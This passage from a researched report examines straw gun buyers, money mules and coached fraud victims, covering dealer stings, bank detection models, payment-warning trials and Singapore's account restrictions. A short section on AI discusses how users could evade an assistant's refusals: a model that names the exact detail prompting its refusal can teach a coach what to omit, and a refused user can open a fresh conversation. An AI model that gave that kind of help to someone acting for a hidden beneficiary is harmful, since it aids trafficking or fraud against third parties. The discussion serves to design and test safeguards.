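| Bad publicity, one Milwaukee store | Guns recovered within a year from someone other than the buyer | Down 66%, later up 203% |
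| Lawsuits and monitoring, ten dealers supplying New York | Chance that New York police recovered a gun they had sold | Down 82% |

The Milwaukee increase came after Congress restricted the release of tracing data in 2003, which protected the store from further publicity. The 203% rise returned the figure roughly to its level before the 66% fall. Recoveries of the store's other guns had also fallen by 48%, so dropping the cheap models cannot fully explain the earlier decline. Webster concludes that the store changed its sales practices while under scrutiny and resumed the old ones when the scrutiny ended.

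The effects are large, but they come from a few places, and Webster led or co-wrote all of the studies. He also summarised the Milwaukee and New York results as a paid expert for Philadelphia, at $600 an hour. Cities choose dealers for a sting because their recent records are bad, and a very bad record tends to improve somewhat even without one. The ten New York dealers with usable records may also differ from the other 14.

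Straw buyers may have moved to other dealers. The New York figure could not show this, because it covered only the dealers who had settled. The Chicago figure is less open to this problem, because it covered new crime guns across the city, and comparison cities did not change at the same time. But criminals can also turn to older guns. Cook and Pollack (2017) note in *The Underground Gun Market* that offenders get most of their guns from relatives, acquaintances and street sources. They warn that the market adapts, so a rule that changes trafficking patterns does not necessarily keep guns from dangerous people.

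All of these interventions gave dealers more to lose by going ahead with a suspicious sale. Staff may also have become better at spotting straw buyers, but a simpler explanation is that dealers stopped ignoring what they could already see. ATF temporarily suspended the licence of one of the Philadelphia shops after a 2016 inspection found that it had knowingly made a straw sale, yet the shop still had no written policy on preventing such sales when its representative testified in 2025.

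Recent settlements are meant to make such policies routine. Everytown Law announced an agreement with a Kansas City area shop that includes annual staff training by an outside consultant, video of all gun transfers, a monthly limit on handguns for new customers, and five years of independent monitoring. In February 2026 the retailer Fleet Farm agreed to pay $1 million and overhaul sales practices in its 17 Minnesota stores, according to The Smoking Gun's *Philadelphia settles with two gun shops as third files for bankruptcy*. Nobody has yet published results for either agreement, and the effect of the training would be hard to separate from that of the monitoring.

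Federal pressure on dealers has eased. ATF has ended both its "zero tolerance" policy of revoking the licences of dealers who wilfully break the law and a programme for monitoring shops that sell many crime guns, according to Fedeli (2026), in *ATF Director Courts the Firearms Industry in Series of Interviews*. If the Milwaukee result holds elsewhere, this could undo some earlier gains.

The "Don't Lie for the Other Guy" campaign has run for more than 25 years but appears never to have been evaluated. According to Vital City's article, which is sympathetic to such efforts, more research is needed to know whether any of these programmes reduce straw purchasing. So the best evidence supports threatening dealers with consequences. Teaching them warning signs is the most widespread measure, but it remains untested.

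### Why people buy guns for others

Operation LIPSTICK (Ladies Involved in Putting a Stop to Inner-City Killing), a nonprofit that began in Boston, works with women at risk of becoming straw buyers. According to Vital City, it examined news stories about women who had bought guns for others and found that many had bought them for boyfriends, relatives or friends they depended on for protection, money or approval. Some spoke of love or loyalty, others feared violence if they refused, and some needed cash for rent, food or drugs. Many did not know they were committing a serious crime, and they usually did not connect the purchase with later shootings. In some circles the practice was normal enough for women to recruit their friends.

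News stories cannot show how common each motive is, because reporters choose dramatic cases and defendants have reason to present themselves sympathetically. But court cases give a similar picture. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Straw’ gun buyers often are women in abusive relationships* (2024) covers more than two dozen cases that prosecutors had brought in Minnesota since 2014. Most involved women whose partner, close friend or relative had pressured them to get a gun.

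One of these women was 21 when she bought a gun for a boyfriend she hoped would become a father figure to her daughter. Another went to prison for 13 months for helping her boyfriend buy and resell at least 15 guns in ten months. Her lawyer described an emotionally abusive relationship, while the prosecutor said she "was free at any moment to disengage".

The head of ATF's St. Paul office told the newspaper that he had never seen a case of someone coerced into straw buying. The disagreement is partly about what counts as coercion. It may well be rare if it means a threat serious enough for a defence of duress, which a former US Attorney said is not available in many of these cases. But the court files contain many examples if it also includes dependence on a partner and fear of them.

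Straw buyers' motives affect which safeguards could work. A poster about prison sentences may stop someone who thinks she is doing a favour. It is much less likely to stop someone who fears her boyfriend more than the law, although a dealer's refusal might give her an excuse to go home without the gun. A warning will deter a buyer who wants the money only if she expects to be caught.

### What carries over to AI

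The method used to test dealers would work for AI with little change. A developer could give a model the same request with randomly assigned stories, as Sorenson and Vittes did, but thousands of times and at little cost. This would measure how often the model helps an apparent straw buyer and how often it turns away someone buying a present. Because dealers responded differently to the two Californian callers, the test should also vary the requester's wording and apparent age. A model might likewise treat people differently for saying the same thing.

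Some Californian retailers refused but explained how to get round the rule. A model could make a similar mistake by naming the exact detail that prompted its refusal, which could teach whoever is coaching the user what to leave out next time.

The warning signs transfer less well to AI assistants. A dealer can see a man pointing at a pistol while a woman takes out her purse. An assistant would have no sign of him unless she mentioned him or pasted in his instructions. A user's unfamiliarity with the subject is an even weaker sign than a gun buyer's, because people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know. A buyer who lies to a dealer does so on a signed form and risks prison, while a user who lies to an assistant about who the answer is for usually risks nothing comparable.

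A dealer can also hold the gun while a background check is pending, ask a colleague, or say that he is not comfortable with the sale. A buyer he refuses has to find another shop and fill in another form, whereas a user refused by a model can open a new conversation within seconds and not mention the boyfriend. A single refusal by a model therefore probably achieves less than one by a dealer, unless the developer can connect the two conversations.

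Finally, police who recover a gun can often use its serial number to trace it to the shop and the first buyer, which gives both a reason to be careful. Tracing also let researchers evaluate the stings. A translated message or a set of instructions has no serial number, and police who find one on a suspect's phone may not know that a model wrote it. A developer that changed how its model handles these requests could easily count refusals, but would have much more trouble finding out whether fewer people came to harm.

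## How do banks find money mules, and what happens to the people they find?

Banks can spot intermediaries more easily than gun dealers can. A dealer sees a straw buyer for a few minutes, but a bank can compare months of a customer's transactions with those of other customers. It sometimes also learns whether a suspicion was right, because police seize the money or an investigator questions the customer. This has let banks build detection systems and measure how well they work. These systems look for accounts that carry criminal money, but an account's transactions show little about what its owner knew.

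### How people become mules

Jeffreson and colleagues surveyed 208 people for a Home Office study. In the previous five years, 99 of them had moved money for someone else, or let someone use their account or card for a fee. These 99 people described 251 such activities. A friend, relative or romantic partner made the request in 80% of the activities, and someone the respondent had not known before made it in only 10%.

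The 80% includes friends and partners whom the respondent knew only online, so some of them may have been scammers who had spent a few weeks getting to know the respondent. It is a share of activities rather than people, so anyone who had muled in several ways counts several times. The survey also could not check where the money came from. It counted people who passed on money as a favour to a friend, and some of that money may have been legal.

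The sample was not representative either. Most respondents came from a commercial research panel, and the researchers kept only those who said they would consider, or had considered, an offer such as a fee for moving money through their account. For the interviews, the team approached 159 people to get nine, after excluding anyone who was under 18, still muling or facing prosecution. Seven of the nine were women, and all were between 24 and 40. The study is therefore much better evidence of how recruitment can happen than of how often each method is used.

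The interviewees, whose names the study changed, mostly thought they were doing a favour or a job. Andrea, a legal adviser, passed on £300,000 for a colleague who said he was having trouble with his bank account. She declined his offer of payment because she saw herself as helping a friend. Linda applied for work as a translator, had a phone interview and received a contract. She translated articles, but she also received payments of £50 to £60 in her account and had to forward them to her manager after deducting a 3% commission. Harry, who had left school without qualifications, answered a Snapchat post by a rapper he had followed for years, then opened a bank account and gave the rapper's supposed friend access to it.

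Dutch criminologist Luuk Bekkers similarly found that recruiters used Instagram and Telegram but also approached people in schoolyards, at metro stations and through vague acquaintances from the neighbourhood. For his doctoral research, described in VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025), he surveyed more than 3,000 young people, analysed recruitment messages on Instagram, ran an online experiment and reviewed 15 completed police investigations.

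Bekkers's dissertation, *Recruiting money mules*, describes people who knew more than the Home Office's nine interviewees. Many admired the luxurious lives of criminals, wanted the money, and thought they were unlikely to get caught. Some recruiters used pressure or threats of violence. Recruiters have also started asking for identity cards instead of bank cards so that they can open accounts themselves, and the person named on such an account may never make a transfer.

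Bekkers, Spithoven and colleagues, in *The involvement mechanisms of cybercrime*, found only a loose pattern in whom recruiters approach. Young people whom recruiters had approached were more likely to be male and to live in large cities, but recruiters on social media were less selective than those who worked in person. A description of the typical mule will become less useful to banks if more recruitment moves online.

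### How people stop

Jeffreson and colleagues found that mules' involvement ended in several ways. Sometimes a bank or the police stepped in, or the recruiter stopped calling. Other mules lost trust in the recruiter, and friends or relatives often helped them see that something was wrong. The study doesn't count how many people left by each route.

Josh, one of the interviewees, thought he had a job distributing products, but only money arrived. He was in a post office filling in a form to send it abroad when he asked his parents for advice. They told him to abandon the transfer, and he did.

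Linda became suspicious while answering the researchers' survey, because its questions described her job. She talked to her husband and tried to call her bank that evening, but could not get through. The next morning she called Citizens Advice, which referred her to an employment advice service, which referred her to the national fraud reporting centre. The centre told her to contact her bank and the police. An AI assistant that told her whom to call could have spared her a night of worry and two unnecessary calls.

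Her experience suggests that a stranger's questions can sometimes have the same effect as a relative's advice, although someone a recruiter has coached may be harder to persuade. Many mules may have no relative to ask. Of the 99 in the survey, 58% said they had been lonely or isolated in the past five years. One interviewee, Leanne, had an abusive partner who cut her off from her family and then got her to move money for him.

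### Why each transfer looks ordinary

The simplest detection systems use fixed rules, such as raising an alert when an account pays more than a set number of new recipients within a set number of days. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on their work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, to describe a familiar trade-off in which strict rules miss careful mules and loosening the rules gives analysts too many false alerts.

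Adjusting the thresholds does not solve the underlying problem that a mule's individual transfers look ordinary. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) gives the example of a payment about the size of a salary, a same-day transfer out, and a cash withdrawal. Many people do all three on payday. Linda's £50 payments were even less likely to attract attention.

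A money mule's account looks odd because of the pattern of its payments. Suppose an account receives wages and pays rent for five months. Then, within a week, eleven strangers each send it £900, and almost all of the money leaves within hours for two new recipients. Any one of these payments could be for a second-hand sofa or a share of a holiday, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of them together. It is even harder if the same two recipients are also getting money from four other new customers who share an address.

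A bank needs the account's history to notice the burst of payments, and it needs other customers' records to notice the shared recipients and address. A rule that checks each transfer separately misses both. Filters that check scam messages one at a time fail for much the same reason, since a friendly message, like a £50 payment, looks ordinary on its own.

### Scoring the whole account

OCBC's newer system gives each customer a score instead of checking transfers against rules. It calculates 280 features, most of which describe transactions over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. These include the amounts coming in and going out, their ratio, and the number of different senders and recipients. Some features compare the past week with the past six months, which helps detect sudden bursts of activity. Others cover the age of the account and the customer's links to people the bank has already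 reported for suspicious transactions.

A program called LightGBM combines these features using decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. It builds the trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike a separate rule for each feature, a tree can combine several questions, so the model can treat a burst of incoming money as suspicious only when, say, the account is also new and the money leaves quickly. The team then adjusts the output so that a score of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance that the customer is a mule.

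The system scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. A language model turns the ten features that most affected each score into a short explanation for the analysts. Analysts liked these explanations, but they are not always accurate. In a test of three language models, the one OCBC chose averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A common error across the three was to exaggerate how much a feature had contributed, occasionally by a factor of ten.

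Zhang and colleagues compared a month of the new system with the old rules. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two.

| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share of alerts that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules a month | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alarms a month | about 82 | about 33 |

On these figures, the bank found about twice as many mules while bothering fewer than half as many innocent customers. That is a big improvement, though the numbers are a little rough, since a hundred investigations a week should come to more than 302 a month. The paper also reports only 60% more detections "beyond existing review workflows", perhaps because the bank was already looking into some of these customers.

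The 89% is the system's precision and doesn't measure how many mules it missed. In a test on past cases, the model caught 82% of mules, but the test covered only customers someone had already reviewed. Nobody knows how many mules are among the tens of thousands of customers that analysts never look at. Analysts also see the score and the explanation before they decide, which could nudge them towards confirming an alert.

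The most influential feature was the customer's age, with older customers getting higher scores. This is profiling as defined earlier, although the system leaves out gender and ethnicity, and Zhang and colleagues say that the use of age needs regular review. In Britain, by contrast, 57% of recorded mule cases in the first half of 2026 involved people under 30, and 17% involved people under 21, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), a report from the UK's main fraud prevention service. Recruiters in the two countries may target different people, or banks may investigate different people. Either way, a British bank that copied OCBC's model without retraining it could suspect the wrong age group.

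### Adding the connections between accounts

OCBC's features include some links between customers, but they reduce each customer to a row of numbers. Ahmad and Deodhar, who work at the technology company Quantiphi, built a model that keeps the links. They used five years of Indian banking records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), which India's central bank set up. The records included 94,063 usable accounts, of which 2.6% were confirmed mules.

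Their model treats the bank's database as a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Every account, customer, transaction, recipient and address is a point, and a line joins any two points that the database links. Two accounts registered at the same address are two steps apart. Over three rounds, the model updates a numerical description of each point using the descriptions of its neighbours. By the end, an account's description reflects its own transactions, the other accounts at its address, and other payments to the recipients it has paid. The model converts this description into a probability that the account belongs to a mule.

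The researchers tested the model on 14,110 accounts held out of its training, of which 373 were mules. It found 337 of the mules, or 90%. It also flagged 68 of the 13,737 other accounts, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. So 83% of the accounts it flagged were mules, although that share would be lower at a bank where mules were rarer.

For comparison, a LightGBM model trained on summaries of the same accounts' histories, without the connections, found 222 mules and raised 58 false alarms. The graph model found 115 more mules and raised ten more false alarms.

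How much the connections help depends on how many alerts a bank can investigate.

| Accounts checked, highest scores first | Mules found by the graph model | Mules found by LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 98 |
| 500 | 340 | 282 |

The simpler model is very good at finding the most obvious mules, so a small team that only has time to check the top hundred accounts would do slightly better without the graph. The difference between the models may also come partly from how the researchers set them up. Letting the graph model sample more of each account's surroundings improved its performance by nearly as much as its whole lead over LightGBM.

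A more important limit is that the model assessed each mule using records up to the day before the bank's investigation ended, so finding nine in ten mules does not mean finding them early. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* describes an analysis by RUSI, a British security think tank, which found that over half of the money entering mule accounts leaves within an hour. Detecting an account weeks later may still protect the next victim, but will rarely help recover money already stolen.

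The innocent accounts had no investigation, so the researchers assessed each one as of the day before its last transaction. If this choice made the innocent accounts' records look systematically different, the model could have learned to recognise that difference, and its results would look better than they should. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that a date unrelated to the account's activity would have been better.

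### What a "confirmed mule" has done

A "confirmed mule" has not necessarily been convicted, because neither system was trained on convictions. Some of OCBC's labels came from police orders to seize money that the police suspected was criminal, and the others came from the bank's own analysts. The Indian labels record the outcome of investigations into accounts, and none of the labels in either system records what the account holder knew.

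Andrea, Linda and a man who sells his account to a gang could therefore all have the same label. That is fine for stopping the money, since the bank has to block the transfer whoever is to blame. But a high score from either model is no evidence that a customer is complicit, because the developers never gave the models examples of the difference.

The labels can also be wrong about people nobody has caught. Ahmad and Deodhar counted every account without a confirmed mule label as innocent. OCBC added uninvestigated customers to its training data as examples of innocent behaviour. Any undetected mules in either group trained the models to treat their behaviour as normal. Some of the 68 false alarms in the Indian test may also have been mules the investigators had missed.

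Bank staff have to work out which mules knew what they were doing. According to Jeffreson and colleagues, staff see a clear difference in how customers respond to an investigation. Unwitting mules tend to answer questions and send screenshots of their conversations with recruiters. Customers whom staff presume to be knowing mules tend not to reply, and one bank employee said that willing mules keep changing their story.

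This risks being circular, since staff may presume that someone knew what they were doing partly because they stayed silent. Innocent people also have reasons to be silent or confused. Harry panicked when his bank wrote to him and was too ashamed to tell anyone. Rachel, an accountant, had moved money for a former colleague, and his evasive answers left her unsure what she had been part of. Someone like Leanne might have been too frightened of her partner to reply.

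### Closed accounts and fraud markers

A bank that suspects a customer can freeze the account while it investigates, or close it. It can also place a Cifas marker on the customer's file, which warns other Cifas members that the bank suspects fraud. Cifas has nearly 800 members, including banks, insurers, retailers and telecoms companies. A marker doesn't require a conviction, but it can make it difficult to get credit, insurance or a job in finance. Support organisations told Jeffreson and colleagues that some people with markers had lost their housing.

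Harry's bank closed his account without giving a reason, and another bank then refused him one. When he eventually saw his credit report, it said "misuse of facilities", which he didn't understand. He had to ask his parents to transfer money for him and stopped going out with friends. Even a temporary freeze can cause hardship. Andrea could not access her salary for about a month, even though her colleague told the police that she was not involved.

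Kathryn was both a mule and the victim of a fraud. She thought she had a digital marketing job buying products with money the company put into her cryptocurrency account. The company later encouraged her to add her own money, and she borrowed £40,000, which she lost. She also received a Cifas marker. Her credit record will suffer for six years, and she has had to stay with her mortgage lender and pay more because switching would mean a credit check. She said she would have been homeless if she had not already owned her home.

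Most of the mules in the survey fared much better. Of the 99, 30% said nothing happened as a result, 13% had an account closed, 9% had trouble opening a new one, 7% had markers on their credit file, and 5% had difficulty finding a job or a university place. Only 3% said police had arrested or charged them. These figures probably understate what happens to mules whom banks detect, because they include people who were never caught and perhaps some whose transfers were legal.

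Across the UK, Cifas recorded more than 13,000 cases linked to muling in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. Muling itself did not necessarily grow that much. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and to a new category for mule cases that Cifas introduced in 2025. The comparison also starts from a low base, because filings had fallen by 17% in the first half of 2025, according to Payments Industry Intelligence.

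The full-year count supports this caution. A 69% rise to 13,000 implies just under 8,000 cases in the first half of 2025, and Cifas counted more than 22,000 cases in the new category for the whole year. If the two counts use the same definition, there were about 14,000 cases in the second half of 2025, and the number has been roughly flat since.

Account closures seem to be far more common than recorded mule cases. Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports at least several times as many closures as the cases Cifas counts in a year. The two figures may cover different periods, and one person can have several accounts, but many people probably lose an account without a mule case appearing in Cifas's database.

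### Victims, offenders or both

Organisations often disagree about how to treat the same person. Jeffreson and colleagues heard of an unwitting mule whose support organisation treated them as a victim, while their bank punished them by closing their account. In another case, a bank referred a victim of romance fraud to a support organisation. The victim, who was lonely and valued the relationship deeply, kept moving money even after the bank warned them that they were becoming an accessory to crime. The organisation could help only victims, so it had to end its support and direct the person elsewhere.

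Under a rule like this, mules lose help just as they become more deeply involved. They also have a reason not to come forward, since they cannot predict whether they will get help or lose their account.

Closing an account can make further crime more likely. One support worker described a young man who, after losing his bank account, seemed to have become involved in "county lines", in which gangs use young people to carry drugs from cities to smaller towns. Another young man's recruiters stabbed him when he refused to do other work for them, and his mother moved the family away. These stories come from people who see the worst cases, so they can't show how often such things happen. But they do show that recruiters can keep pressuring a customer after his bank has made him useless to them as a mule.

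British police can respond less punitively by giving a suspected mule a *cease-and-desist notice*, an instruction to stop with a warning that they may be prosecuted if they don't. Police generally reserve these notices for first-time offenders and consider them especially suitable for unwitting or vulnerable people. Compliance is voluntary, and the notice is unlikely to appear on a basic criminal record check, though it may appear on an enhanced one. Police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that the notices work well for people who have made only one or a few transfers. None of the nine interviewees had received one, and some forces use them much more than others. The researchers call for a proper evaluation.

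Leanne's partner secretly set up repeated transfers through her account, and when she cancelled them he raped her. She later escaped to her mother's house, and her stepfather helped her call the bank. The bank kept her account open with extra safeguards, refunded some of the money her partner had stolen, and froze his account instead of hers. Police investigated the abuse and referred her to a fraud awareness course, which she found useful.

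But the bank could not do this until she was safe enough to explain what had happened. Some survey respondents suggested that banks offer a warning password, which would let a customer ask for help without alerting the person coercing them. An interviewee with an abusive partner said that she might have contacted the police silently if she had known she could.

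## Can a direct question or a warning reach someone who has been coached?

A warning password would help only a customer who knows someone is forcing her to move money. Many customers think the payment is a good idea because a fraudster has persuaded them to send the money themselves, which is called *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud. In Singapore, 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026 involved transfers of this kind, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

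These payers lose their own money instead of helping to harm somebody else, so they are not quite intermediaries in the sense used so far. But like intermediaries, they answer questions after a hidden beneficiary has told them what to say, so trials with them are probably the best evidence on whether asking or warning works.

### How fraudsters prepare people for the bank's questions

The British consumer group Which? commissioned interviews with 20 APP fraud victims in the summer of 2022. In its report, *The Psychology of Scams*, a victim it calls Ruth describes losing £9,000 to a man who posed as a member of her bank's fraud department. He knew which screen her banking app would show next and told her what to press on each one. He also told her when a fraud warning was about to appear and said they needed to override it.

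Aliyah's fraudster told her that a warning would appear with her first instalment and that he would remove it for the next one. Her bank didn't repeat the warning for a second payment to the same person, so he seemed to have kept his promise. She took this as a sign that he controlled her account, and the bank's warning therefore made the fraud more convincing.

Fraudsters also tell people what to hide. Bella's fraudster told her not to mention cryptocurrency in the payment description, claiming that some countries restrict it. *Would I lie to you?* (2026), from the Australian bank ANZ, describes more elaborate coaching. Customers assure staff that they have done their own research and nobody is helping them. Some walk into branches wearing headphones, or with a phone in their pocket, and receive live instructions on how to answer. ANZ says such coaching is increasing but gives no numbers.

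Some people believe the false answers they give, while others knowingly lie. Susan, who sent £2,200 to someone posing as her daughter, remembers a cashier asking something like whether she was sure it was genuine, and at the time she was. ANZ's customers know they are lying to the bank, and do so because the fraudster has convinced them that the bank wants to keep them out of a good investment.

Susan and ANZ's customers will all answer no to "Is this a scam?" A factual question is more likely to work. Susan could have said truthfully that she had not spoken to her daughter on the phone, and might then have called her. A customer with headphones knows that somebody is telling him what to say, so he would have to lie about it. He may well be willing to, since he is already lying about other things.

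Many of the victims had doubts and tried to check. Ruth asked the caller how she could know he wasn't a fraudster, and he listed her recent transactions. Which? argues that by the time of payment, victims believed the story so fully that they quickly pushed doubts aside. However, Which? interviewed only people who had paid, so we can't learn from its study how often a question or warning succeeds. It was also campaigning for banks to reimburse victims, which gave it a reason to stress how little the victims could have done.

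Banks do not seem to help many people avoid fraud either. *In their own words*, a study of victims and near victims of fraud, found that only 2.2% of respondents had avoided a fraud by contacting their bank for information. Banks had stopped a transaction in seven cases.

### Trials of payment warnings

The largest relevant experiment is by Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*. They randomly assigned UK adults to one of eight versions of a mock banking app, and 8,958 completed all three payment tasks: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop advertised on Facebook Marketplace, and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had an incentive to avoid it and make the legitimate payments.

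The researchers tried three changes to the app. They added messages about how much money the user could lose, showed warnings only when a payment looked risky, and added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank.

| Version of the app | Participants who paid the fraudster | Legitimate payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Warnings only on risky payments | No significant change | About 65% |
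| Ordinary warnings plus buttons | About 10% | About 43% |
| Buttons, with warnings only on risky payments | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made by far the biggest difference. Adding messages about losing money to the ordinary app cut fraudulent payments by only 18%, or about four percentage points. When the fraud came third, the messages had no significant effect, perhaps because participants had got used to them, but the buttons worked at least as well as before.

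The messages also did nothing against the fake tax demand. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people facing it were more afraid of legal trouble than of losing money. If so, a warning has to address whatever is driving the person to act.

People shown the buttons also completed fewer legitimate payments. One payment in three was fraudulent in the experiment, but the share at a real bank is tiny, so nearly all the payments the buttons interrupted there would be genuine. The harm to honest customers might be smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers told participants that some payments might not be legitimate, which probably made them warier than usual. Some real customers would also come back to a payment they had postponed.

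The biggest limitation here is that nobody was coaching the participants. Ruth's fraudster would presumably have told her to ignore the cancel button, as he did with the warning. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) comes a little closer to her situation with an experiment based on the stages of a phone scam. The researchers gave 30 people a single warning and compared them with 30 who received none. The warned group was slightly more suspicious, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.34). The paper concludes that a single warning is not enough. That may be right, but groups of 30 are too small to rule out a useful effect.

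Warnings may work better when the fraudster is not around. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, studied older people who had already paid a mail scam. They randomly assigned addresses to receive nothing, a letter from the US Postal Inspection Service, or the letter and five further mailings. The letter told people that they had paid a scammer and might be targeted again. The campaign reduced repeat victimisation, whereas *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* notes that there is little evidence that general publicity works. The letters had the advantage of telling people about something they had actually done.

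### Training bank staff to ask

BankSafe is an online course that teaches bank employees to recognise and stop the financial exploitation of older customers. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, developed it, and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology evaluated it in a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees at 82 financial institutions. According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019), trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for the others, and reported more than four times as many suspected cases.

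The trained employees saved $900,915 in total, and the others saved $54,384. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* presents this as 16 times more money, but the groups differed in size. Dividing each group's total by its average per employee gives about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones, so the twelvefold difference per employee is the fairer figure.

Even this comparison may exaggerate the effect. AARP's announcement doesn't say how employees ended up in one group or the other, and branches with keener staff may have been more likely to take the course. The outcome also depends partly on employees' judgement, since someone who has just learned to recognise exploitation will report more of it, including some cases that an untrained colleague would have handled the same way but not reported. The announcement gives no count of honest customers whom staff questioned or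 delayed. Still, a twelvefold difference is large enough that some of it is probably due to the training.

Other figures for money saved are weaker because they lack a comparison group. Singapore's police say they averted more than S$99.5 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by texting over 9,180 victims, but to know this they would need to know how much those people would otherwise have sent. AARP's later figures for BankSafe's savings are also estimates. According to AARP's footnote, they combine self-reported account data with the results of the original pilot, so they don't independently confirm those results.

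One of AARP's success stories shows how a conversation can work. A woman in her sixties walked into a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. A cheque or wire transfer wouldn't do. The manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and asked about the boat, but the woman couldn't give any details. After 20 minutes she began to tell the truth. A man posing as a county sheriff had threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty unless she fed the cash into a cryptocurrency machine.

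Pitts asked why the police would want money in a machine at a shop. She also had the woman fetch her phone from her car. The fraudster had been on hold for 40 minutes. According to AARP, the woman was not fully convinced until she went to a police station and officers told her there was no warrant.

The fraudster had given her a reason for the withdrawal but no supporting details, and he could not supply any because the phone was in the car. Pitts might have struggled if the customer had been on the phone with him. Convincing her also took much more than one question, because she needed privacy, time, and confirmation from a source the fraudster did not control.

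### Gift cards and shop staff

Fraudsters often ask for payment in gift cards, so shop assistants have a chance to intervene. For *Protecting Retail Customers from Gift Card Payment Scams* (2022), Bailey and DeLiema sent secret shoppers to 23 stores in a large American city to buy $400 to $1,000 in gift cards. Nearly 80% of the stores had signs warning about gift card fraud. More than 40% required a manager's approval, but a manager became involved in only five purchases. They estimated that existing measures would limit purchases in only about 22% of gift card frauds.

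In the AARP podcast episode *Gift Card Theft Part 2*, DeLiema says some cashiers told shoppers about the store's gift card limit and then offered to split the purchase to get around it. They were trying to be helpful, much like the gun retailers who refused a straw purchase and then explained how to complete it.

About a quarter of people who bought gift cards to pay a supposed debt say that a shop employee warned them, according to AARP's *The Problem with America's Favorite Gift* (2022). AARP also reports that potential victims avoid losing money more than half the time when a third party intervenes. This figure may overstate how often warnings work. It comes from people who themselves reported an intervention, according to AARP's *Working Collaboratively with Retailers to Fight Gift Card Fraud*, and people may be more likely to remember and report a warning that saved them than one they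 dismissed. AARP (2022) nevertheless used the figure to project how much money retailers could save customers by training staff.

The manner of asking may also matter. In News 12 New Jersey's *Security guard prevents customer from falling prey to gift card scam*, a guard named Solangy Ramos asked an elderly man what occasion his gift cards were for, but he didn't want to discuss it. She then told him that her grandmother had fallen for such a scam. He thanked her and rushed out, looking relieved. Her story let him change his mind without having to explain himself, though one case can't show that this approach generally works better.

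### Measures that do not depend on the answer

If a coached person will not answer truthfully, a bank can still delay the payment, which removes the urgency that many fraudsters rely on. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the clearest trigger for paying in job scams, but did not test whether a cooling-off period reduces payments. Singapore's major banks have added waiting periods for risky steps such as raising a transfer limit, and since October 2025 they have blocked or held some transfers that would drain large sums from an account. No trial has isolated the effect of these measures.

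A delay of a day or two is less useful against patient fraudsters. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Singapore's minister of state for home affairs, Sun (2025), describes a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man who said he worked on an oil rig and would marry her. She kept paying even though her family and the police tried to dissuade her.

Another option is to involve somebody the customer trusts. Since 2026, members of Singapore's state pension scheme have been able to name up to two people to receive copies of notifications about important transactions. The member chooses them before a fraudster can isolate her. But this would be little help to someone like Leanne, the money mule with an abusive partner, if she had named him.

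In Britain, bank staff who suspect fraud can call the police to the branch under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. An officer has more authority than a cashier and can contradict a fraudster who claims to be from the police, which is what the woman in Columbus needed when she believed a fake sheriff.

Governments can also give banks more reason to stop suspicious payments, whatever the customer says. Since October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to reimburse victims of APP fraud. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the payments regulator, found that losses through the UK's main instant payment system then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Some fraud may have moved outside the scope of the rules, according to the evaluation's summary report, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam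 Policies* (2026). As with gun dealers, the evidence for holding the business responsible is at least as good as the evidence for teaching its staff warning signs.

### Blocking the payment in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 deals with people who won't believe the warning. Police can order banks to restrict a person's account if they reasonably believe that he will send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect him. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) says police may use this power only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince him.

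An order stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. The person can ask the police for access to money for living expenses and bills, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. Each order lasts up to 30 days and police can extend it five times, so it has to end after 180 days, even if the person still wants to pay the scammer.

Before the law took effect, the government expected five to ten orders a month, but police issued only 18 in the first year. There is no way to tell whether police persuaded most people by other means or missed cases in which an order would have helped. When Parliament debated the law, Sun said that the police did not track how often their attempts to engage potential victims succeeded.

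*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, gives more detail on the first 12 orders as of mid-February 2026. Nine were still in force. Of the other three, police lifted one because they judged the person was no longer at risk, and two reached the maximum length. So even six months of blocked payments and persuasion may not be enough for some people. The ministry did not say whether those two went on to pay.

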